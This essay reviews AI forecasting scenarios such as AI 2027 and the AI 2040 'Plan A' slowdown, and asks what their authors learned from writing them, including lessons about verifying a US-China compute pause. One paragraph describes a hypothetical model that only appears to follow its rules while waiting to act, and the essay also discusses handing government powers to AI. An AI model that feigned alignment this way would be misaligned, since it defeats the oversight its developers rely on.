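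Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*), and it moved to November 2027 in August. By November the whole team thought that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers, a harder job, would probably arrive in 2027. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but such large moves within a year suggest that the latest date is not settled.

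There are good reasons for caution about the November result. It concerns one company, and METR thought that anything from a 1.3-fold to a threefold acceleration was possible. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company removed a lot from the published report and that this makes METR's work harder to check. Lifland and colleagues wrote their update in a hurry and warned that it might contain errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50 per cent.

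Ramez Naam thinks the test scores themselves are misleading in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI, he finds that the systems can handle only much shorter research tasks than AI 2027's curve predicts, and that the gap is growing. The test scores and Naam's finding could both be right, since a system can improve quickly at tidy tests but slowly at messy work. But the feedback in AI 2027 requires AI to be good at real research.

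Other causal claims in the story will be harder to grade. In the April 2027 episode, OpenBrain's safety team tries to find out whether its model has absorbed the company's rules or has only learned to look as if it has. The model's behaviour fits both explanations. Somebody grading the scenario in the real world would have the same difficulty, because one would expect a year without visible misbehaviour from both an honest system and a dishonest one that was waiting to act.

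The endings of AI 2027 may never get a fair test. At most one of them can happen, and which one depends on a decision by a few people. Since August 2026, the team has forecast only what will happen if AI development goes as fast as technically possible, and in November it called for the whole industry to pause or slow down substantially. If the companies did pause and nothing dramatic happened in 2027, that would not show whether the forecast was right or wrong.

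## Judging AI scenarios by what their writers learned

Writing the endings of *AI 2027* may have taught the team something, even if nobody can ever grade those endings. Kokotajlo thinks it did. He told the journalist Jasmine Sun in a 2025 interview, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that a big reason to write scenarios is that "you actually learn things from doing it". He gave some examples, and Lifland and the rest of the team have since added others.

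The team's examples need different kinds of checking. Some are claims about the world, which anyone can compare with what happens. Others are lessons that depend on a condition that may never be met, so a critic has to examine the reasoning instead. The team also reports changes of plan, which are fairly easy to confirm because they concern what the planners did, but confirming a change doesn't show that it improved the plan.

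### Chatbots and companies that fall behind

Kokotajlo's first example comes from "What 2026 Looks Like", his 2021 scenario. Writing it one year at a time, he reached a point where everyone was talking to chatbots. He realized that people would ask about the chatbots' feelings and opinions, so companies would have to decide how the chatbots should answer. He guessed that companies would train them to stick to an official line, which would make them dull, and that customers would then demand more personality. He says he wouldn't have thought about any of this if he hadn't been writing year by year.

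It was a good guess for 2021. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, then brought it back for paying customers within days because so many people missed its personality. But Kokotajlo couldn't have known in 2021 that he was right. Writing the scenario led him to a good question about chatbots, and he learned the answer as everyone else did, when companies released them.

His second example comes from an unpublished scenario he wrote while working at OpenAI. Suppose one company takes the lead and its AI begins to speed up its own research. The companies a few months behind then have a new reason to call for regulation and openness, because new rules would now hold back the leader most. Kokotajlo says he hadn't thought of this before he worked through the rivalry.

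The reasoning is plausible, and a researcher could test it by comparing what companies say about regulation when they are ahead and when they are behind. One case seems to fit. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in the same month he registered his own AI company, xAI. But Musk had already been warning about AI for years. A company that is behind may also oppose new rules because they would stop it from catching up. Until somebody makes the comparison, Kokotajlo's claim about incentives is a hypothesis, and a story in which companies behave that way is not evidence for it.

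### Lie detectors and a missing ending

While writing *AI 2027*, the team stopped to play wargames when it reached the strangest parts of 2027. In one game, the players had their superhuman AI systems build a reliable lie detector. The detector immediately changed the treaty negotiations, because each country could question the other's leaders every day about whether anyone was cheating. The president in the game also used it to test his own officials' loyalty, and many of them failed, which led to a coup and a counter-coup. Kokotajlo called this perhaps his favourite example of something the team hadn't thought about until it happened in a game.

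The conditional lesson is that if AI produces reliable lie detectors, treaties become easier to enforce, and leaders gain a dangerous weapon against their own officials. The second consequence seems right. The first also requires each country to trust the detector, and a country whose AI designed it might have rigged it. The condition is also weakly supported, since Kokotajlo's grounds for it were mainly that such a device is "probably possible". Still, the game served the purpose of role-play, because several people with different aims found uses for the device that the writers had not considered on their own.

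Lifland's example is a failed attempt to write an ending, which he described in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast episode that came out in August 2026 but was recorded before the team released *AI 2040*. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the leading company slows down for only a few months, which is long enough to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The team also wanted an ending that would work if a few months were not enough. They tried for a while but couldn't write one that seemed realistic, because it needed governments to act in ways they found hard to believe. Lifland thinks the attempt was valuable, and he accepts that the published ending depends on a good deal of luck.

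The lesson is that if alignment takes years, one company's short lead won't give it enough time, which is nearly a matter of arithmetic. The further conclusion, that a long slowdown is politically unrealistic, is less secure, because the team's failure to write that story may reflect its own limits. Its members knew a lot about AI, and one had worked on AI policy in Washington, but a retired arms negotiator might have seen how a slowdown could happen. People also tend to judge an event less likely when they find it hard to picture, as Sherman found in an experiment with imagined diseases.

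The same people later did write a long slowdown, by assuming that the American government would act far more wisely than they expected. So the team learned from the failed ending which assumption it would have to change, a benefit that Lifland doesn't mention.

### Scenario scrutiny

The team uses this sort of failure to test policies. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025, asks anyone who proposes an AI policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking "what happens next?" and check whether the world in the story is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone has already done whatever best serves their interests, given what the others are doing. If the writer can't produce such a story, the team considers that "a big red flag". Requiring a story may be reasonable, but a good one doesn't prove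 that the policy is good.

Some proposals turn out to have very little content. Somebody may call for the democratic, multinational development of advanced AI with no idea what this would involve. Other proposals rest on a bad analogy. Governments have often helped workers retrain when machines took their jobs, but if AI can do all office work, it may soon do their new jobs too. Many American strategies end with beating China to advanced AI. The team quotes the essayist Gwern, who asks what the United States would then do with its lead, which might last a year. He doubts that the people who want to win the race have decided.

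The method can also show that a policy misses the main problem. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a model it doesn't trust, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. A law that made AI companies pay for the harm they cause would not help OpenBrain much in deciding what to do. The team accepts that such a law might be useful against other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI, and that a modest policy doesn't have to solve everything. It suggests that supporters of a modest policy describe a future in which the policy matters, then ask how far they had to depart from what they expect in order to write it.

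The liability example also shows a limit of the method. Whether a story seems plausible depends on what the reader already expects. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly could write a sensible story in which courts and insurers gradually make companies more careful. The AI Futures Project replies that people can then argue about which future is more likely, and that having two stories makes the argument clearer. That's fair, but it means people have to judge which future is more likely before they can say whether a policy has passed.

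A reader of the post objected to the question about equilibrium because governments often don't follow their interests. The reader said that a public insult from Xi Jinping, for example, could change American policy on AI without changing America's situation. The team answers in a footnote that a story may include irrational behaviour if it explains why the behaviour happens. Even so, someone who keeps asking whether each actor is following its incentives will probably be better at noticing plans that rely on too much goodwill than plans that rely too heavily on people acting rationally.

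The team admits that scenarios have four drawbacks. A story doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of, since it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability". It takes longer to read than a list of principles. Its writers may become more confident while staying confused about whatever they skipped. They may also become too attached to one path and recommend policies that only work on that path. To address these problems, the team proposes footnotes, summaries, outside reviewers and more scenarios. It also claims, without evidence, that scrutiny reduces confusion more than abstract argument does. That may be true, but experiments have found that scenarios can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

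### The treaty that nobody could check

The post's best example comes from the team's own work. In a draft of its next scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had a superhuman coder. The writers then noticed that each country would want to check that the other had really paused, and that much of the technology for checking didn't exist yet. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American programme that paid for Covid vaccines in 2020. They say this also changed their real-world policy priorities.

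This is a conditional lesson that led to a change of plan. If the two countries agree to pause before anyone has built the technology, the agreement will be much harder to enforce. The reasoning holds whether superhuman coders arrive in 2027 or 2032, but it does depend on some facts, such as how long the devices take to build and whether they work. People can also act on this lesson now, which makes it more useful than the one about lie detectors.

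### AI 2040: Plan A

The finished scenario came out on 9 July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as a proposal to slow everything down. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years.

The two countries start by taking joint control of the supply of AI chips. They track down nearly all the existing chips and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. AI keeps improving at a controlled pace until the mid-2030s, when they stop at systems about as good as the best human experts. They use those systems to work on alignment, and around 2040 they hand over some of the powers of government to AI. This period would not feel slow to anyone living through it. The economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid work by 2036 or 2037, according to Rodriguez and Cox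 (2026), summarising Kokotajlo's interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast that July.

Kokotajlo described four principles behind the plan: buy time, make AI research public, spread the technology widely, and keep the progress reversible. The last principle addresses a problem that the other three would create. Companies would keep building data centres during a long slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, they could race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. The plan calls for destroying the newer data centres if that happens. Another conditional lesson, then, is that a slowdown without this safeguard could end in a faster race than the one it stopped.

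Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at between 5 and 20 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. On those figures, the world has between about a 4 and 17 per cent chance of both adopting the plan and avoiding catastrophe. Plan A's recommendation is only as good as the many smaller forecasts it contains, such as how China would respond to an offer or how fast the economy would grow.

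Scott Alexander, who helped write parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten that it combines wishes and forecasts. The authors chose to have America make only good decisions, but everyone else has to behave believably, which includes trying to cheat when they would benefit. Alexander also reports that Kokotajlo intends the plan as a minimum standard, so voters can ask whether a politician's alternative would lead to a better outcome than Plan A.

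Many readers couldn't apply the rule about America, even though it is clear enough in principle. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes "Selective Optimism", a critique by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the Plan A team paid to help criticise and improve the scenario while they were writing it. To its credit, the team asked Ngo to publish his remaining objections when the scenario came out. Ngo calls Plan A an "optimistic forecast", something between a prediction and a recommendation. Readers can't tell which events the team wants and which it included because they seemed realistic.

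Ngo's main example is the handover of power to AI in 2040. It could be the best future the authors can imagine, the best one they think is achievable, or one they expect to be easy to sell. Ngo would prefer a much slower handover, and so would the authors, according to Zvi. Alexander's account supports Ngo's complaint. In the story, the AIs start racing towards superintelligence soon after the handover, but Alexander says this is "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, people should let them wait. So the date in the scenario's title is partly a narrative choice.

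Ngo advised the team to remove all the dates after the agreement. Zvi disagrees, because a story like this needs dates and critics would have mocked one without them. He adds that Thomas Larsen, a co-author, has pointed readers to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. That helps, but few readers will look it up. A label beside each major event ("we want this", "we expect this", "we needed a date") would take little space.

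Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, objected, much as Mintzberg did, that this way of preparing leaves too little room for the trial and error that real life requires. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the exact opposite is true. The plan does leave some room for trial and error, since the countries raise the limit on AI in steps and can extend the pause if alignment remains unsolved. But it leaves much less room for trying out the agreement itself, because a failed first attempt could restart the race.

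### Planning for a world like today's

AI 2040 covers fourteen years, and its later chapters depend on inventions that nobody has made. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a more modest exercise that he called nearcasting. It means working out what people should do about transformative AI, assuming it arrives in a world much like today's. One version assumes that companies will build it soon, using roughly their present methods.

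Karnofsky used nearcasts because he had to decide which projects to fund and wanted to know how serious the danger from AI was. People's estimates of the risk ranged from about 1 to 99 per cent. They were imagining an event that might be decades away, without knowing how AI would work by then or how much safety research people would have done. A nearcast makes fixed assumptions about both. Karnofsky compared it to asking where a ship is pointed now instead of where it will end up.

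The assumption makes arguments more concrete, because people can discuss real companies and laws. But the lessons apply only to whatever stays the same. A nearcast from the summer of 2022 would have described a world without ChatGPT, so planners would have to repeat the exercise every year or two. Repeating it would help them learn, because they could compare each version with the last and see which conclusions still held.

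The Government Office for Science avoids Ngo's problem by assuming in its five scenarios for 2030 that the UK government does nothing new. Officials can then add their own policy to each scenario and see how it performs. A retraining scheme might work well in "Slow Burn", where AI disrupts only certain sectors and roles, but could be hopeless in "Transformation Economy", where AI pushes people out of most tasks. A policy that works in only one of the five scenarios is a gamble on that scenario happening. Testing policies against all five also reduces the danger of becoming attached to a single path.

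The office chose its stories by a fairly mechanical process. For the first set, made in 2023, it identified five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how widely people would use it. It took two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Its staff removed the ones that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 update kept the same basic approach.

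The paper does not estimate how likely each story is. Officials can test a policy without such estimates, but if two policies do well in different stories and a department can afford only one, it needs a forecast, even an unwritten one, to choose between them.

The office says the earlier scenarios are in regular demand and that departments have used them widely. This shows that officials like the scenarios, but the business students also gave high marks to stories that had made their forecasts worse. If a department had learned something from the scenarios, it could name a policy it changed as a result.

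### How far to trust the writers' reports

What Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues learned is reported mostly in their own later accounts, and one reason for caution is that memory can be unreliable. When Sun asked Kokotajlo about his first scenario, he described a workshop in 2019 and said that "What 2026 Looks Like" came two years later. He then corrected himself, because he thought it might have grown out of that workshop. The slip is trivial, and he was open about it, but it shows how hard it is to remember years later where an idea came from.

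Interviews also select for good examples. Sun asked Kokotajlo what he had learned, and he chose things he still believed. Nobody asked which of the ideas he got from writing scenarios had turned out to be wrong. He did mention that an early draft of *AI 2027* probably had California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, becoming law. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, and the published version has no meaningful regulation of AI. Correcting the draft was sensible, but without the interview readers would not have known that the team had made a wrong political forecast.

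There is also no comparison group, and the team might have noticed the verification problem without writing a scenario. It had met a very similar problem before *AI 2027* came out, in the wargame with the lie detectors, when the president's advisers asked how they could know that China would keep to the treaty. So the team already knew that treaties need checking, as arms negotiators have for generations. It seems to have learned from the later draft that someone has to start building the verification technology years before the treaty. That is worth knowing, but it's a smaller discovery than it first appears.

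The time spent writing a scenario matters too. Kokotajlo guessed that "What 2026 Looks Like" took him about two months at half-time, or one month of full-time work. He estimated that *AI 2027* took more like five people working full-time for over half a year, or at least thirty person-months. Lifland remembers fewer full-time staff, but *AI 2027* clearly took many times as much work. Kokotajlo's example from the earlier scenario is about as good as the ones from *AI 2027*. The extra work may have been worthwhile because it made the forecasts better or attracted more readers. If learning were the only aim, though, the same people might have learned more by writing ten short scenarios with different assumptions. The team says that even a one-page scenario is better than nothing.

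The writers' lessons are specific, and some are unflattering. People who only wanted to defend their work would be unlikely to admit that they had failed to write a realistic good ending, or that their imaginary treaty depended on machines that didn't exist. Their reports are reasonable evidence for the weak claim that planning has some benefit besides prediction, but not that the benefit was large or that another method would have taught the team less.

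### Whether readers learn too

The team wanted readers to write their own scenarios, partly so that *AI 2027* would become one of many and people would stop mistaking it for a certainty. It held a contest, but Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that about 15 people entered and most of the entries were very poor. Lifland told AXRP he was disappointed that so little good work had built on the scenario, especially since it had received far more attention than he expected.

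Fifteen entries is a tiny number for something that millions of people read, but it's weak evidence of what most of them learned, because a good scenario takes weeks to write and people can learn from one without writing their own. Lifland thinks that many readers moved in the right direction by accepting that powerful AI could arrive soon, and that newcomers to AI safety may have a clearer idea of the danger than they would have got elsewhere. Both would be good if the scenario is roughly right, but if it's badly wrong, it has given the same readers a clear idea of something that won't happen.

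The writers also learned from their readers. Before titotal published his critique of the timelines model, a reader called Peter Johnson had pointed out problems that led Lifland to find faults in the model. When the AI Futures Project announced AI 2040, a reader noticed that a footnote put world output growth in the 2030s at "200x orders of magnitude". The authors presumably meant 200 times, since an order of magnitude is a factor of ten and 200 of them would multiply the economy by a number with at least two hundred zeros.

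Another reader objected, more seriously, that the scenario left out the possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies. The reader thought voters might well like this, and doubted that a deal with China was compatible with private ownership. People could make objections like these because the scenario was detailed, whereas a vague call for international cooperation would have given them nothing to correct.

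A few readers have also described what they learned from Plan A. Marius Hobbhahn, quoted by Zvi, first thought the plan was unrealistic because too many unlikely things had to go right. He later decided that this showed how hard the problem was. Andy Masley, an early reviewer, had no firm view on whether the plan's assumptions were true, but was surprised by how hard it was to find flaws in what followed from them. His lesson is also conditional, since it covers only what follows if the assumptions are true.

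Most people will learn much less than either of them. Zvi expects that most of those who encounter Plan A won't read it and will reduce it to a few sentences, beginning with "We should slow down AI development." They will learn what the authors recommend but not why. The authors learned about verification because they got stuck in the middle of a draft, and readers can't get that experience from a summary.

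### Keeping a record

A team that wants credit for learning could keep a record while it works. Before starting, each writer would write down their beliefs about the main questions, with probabilities, and rank the policies they would support. During the work, they would log each important change of mind with the date, the reason and the source, such as a chapter that wouldn't work, a wargame, a reviewer or the news. For each lesson, they would then have to identify a decision it affected and at least one claim that somebody could check. Finally, an outsider would compare the log with the opening notes and check a random sample of all the lessons, including embarrassing ones.

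The government office already does a little of this. Its 2026 report lists the changes to its method since 2023 and some of the reasons for them. For example, the office now treats job losses separately from AI adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from what it does to their jobs.

The table shows what a record of the verification lesson might contain. The first and last entries are suggestions, while the others draw on what the team, Alexander and Kokotajlo have said.

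| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Before writing | The chance that the US and China could check a pause within six months of agreeing to one; verification's rank among the team's priorities |
| Change and reason | The draft treaty came before the technology needed to check it, so the team added a crash programme earlier in the story |
| Decision | Treat verification as urgent, and encourage engineers to build the devices now |
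| Claims to check | The technology would take one to two years; large data centres that countries could declare hold about 99 per cent of AI computing power; the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion |
| Outside review | An arms inspector and a chip engineer, neither of whom worked on the scenario |

The first entry matters most, because nobody can reconstruct it later. The team says that its priorities changed, but without the earlier ranking an outsider can't tell whether verification rose to first place from tenth or from second. Alexander mentions in Astral Codex Ten that he recently recommended grants to organisations working on verification technology. The record should include such decisions, though he doesn't say that the scenario prompted this one.

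Readers can also use the claims in the table to check whether the lesson was right. Alexander wrote in July 2026 that the technology would take one to two years to prepare. If engineers started then and took two years, they would finish in July 2028, before the point in 2028 or 2029 when Kokotajlo imagines a president making the choice. If the work took four years, they would finish in mid-2030, and the treaty would have the same gap the writers found in their draft.

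The share of chips that inspectors can find matters just as much. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent for a secret project. If they found only 95 per cent, the secret project could have more than three times as many chips. Alexander says the team expects a secret project to need more than a decade to become dangerous, but with three times the chips it might need much less.

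A record would also help explain later changes. By late July, less than three weeks after the scenario came out, Kokotajlo thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Rodriguez and Cox give part of his reasoning, which is that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress also slows China's. Lawfare, announcing another interview, mentions that he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt Plan A. He may have learned these things from writing the scenario, from critics such as Ngo, or from the reaction in Washington. If a critic could have persuaded him with a two-page memo before he began, the changes shouldn't be credited to the months of writing.

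A team can cheaply test whether it needs to write a scenario to learn its main lesson. Before writing the next one, it could send a one-page outline of the plan to ten people who have negotiated or inspected arms agreements, and ask each for the plan's weakest points. The team would leave the answers sealed until it had finished the scenario. If most of the ten had written "you can't check this yet", the team could have learned its most important lesson just by asking them.

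The two governments may never negotiate a pause, in which case nobody will see whether a treaty without verification would have failed. The verification devices are easier to test, because engineers could install them in a single data centre and pay a rival team to try to hide a large training run.
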